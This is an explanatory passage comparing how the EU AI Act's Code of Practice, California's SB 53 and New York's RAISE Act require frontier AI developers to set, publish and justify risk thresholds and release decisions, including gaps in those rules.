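According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can follow the Code or use another method to show that it complies with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission could enforce from 2 August 2026. A developer that signs the Code must describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its "risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. It must also outline the safeguards each tier would require. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the tiers must be measurable.

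Under a commitment reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must then use these criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model. It must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and explain how and why it makes any later change. This discourages silent changes, but a developer could still change a criterion after seeing the scores if the release were a month away. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework and any updates, so at least a regulator can compare the versions.

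California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but requires less explanation. One of its provisions, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card. The section does not require developers to explain how they got from the results to the verdict, or what would have changed the verdict.

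A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A card that repeated a reassuring verdict but left out an earlier warning about the test might count as misleading, though the exception could make this hard to prove.

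Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no penalty for missing a standard shared by all developers. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because precise ones are easier to violate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anterola and colleagues say that it and SB 53 require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which they describe as those that materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must still judge whether a test score indicates that such harm is likely.
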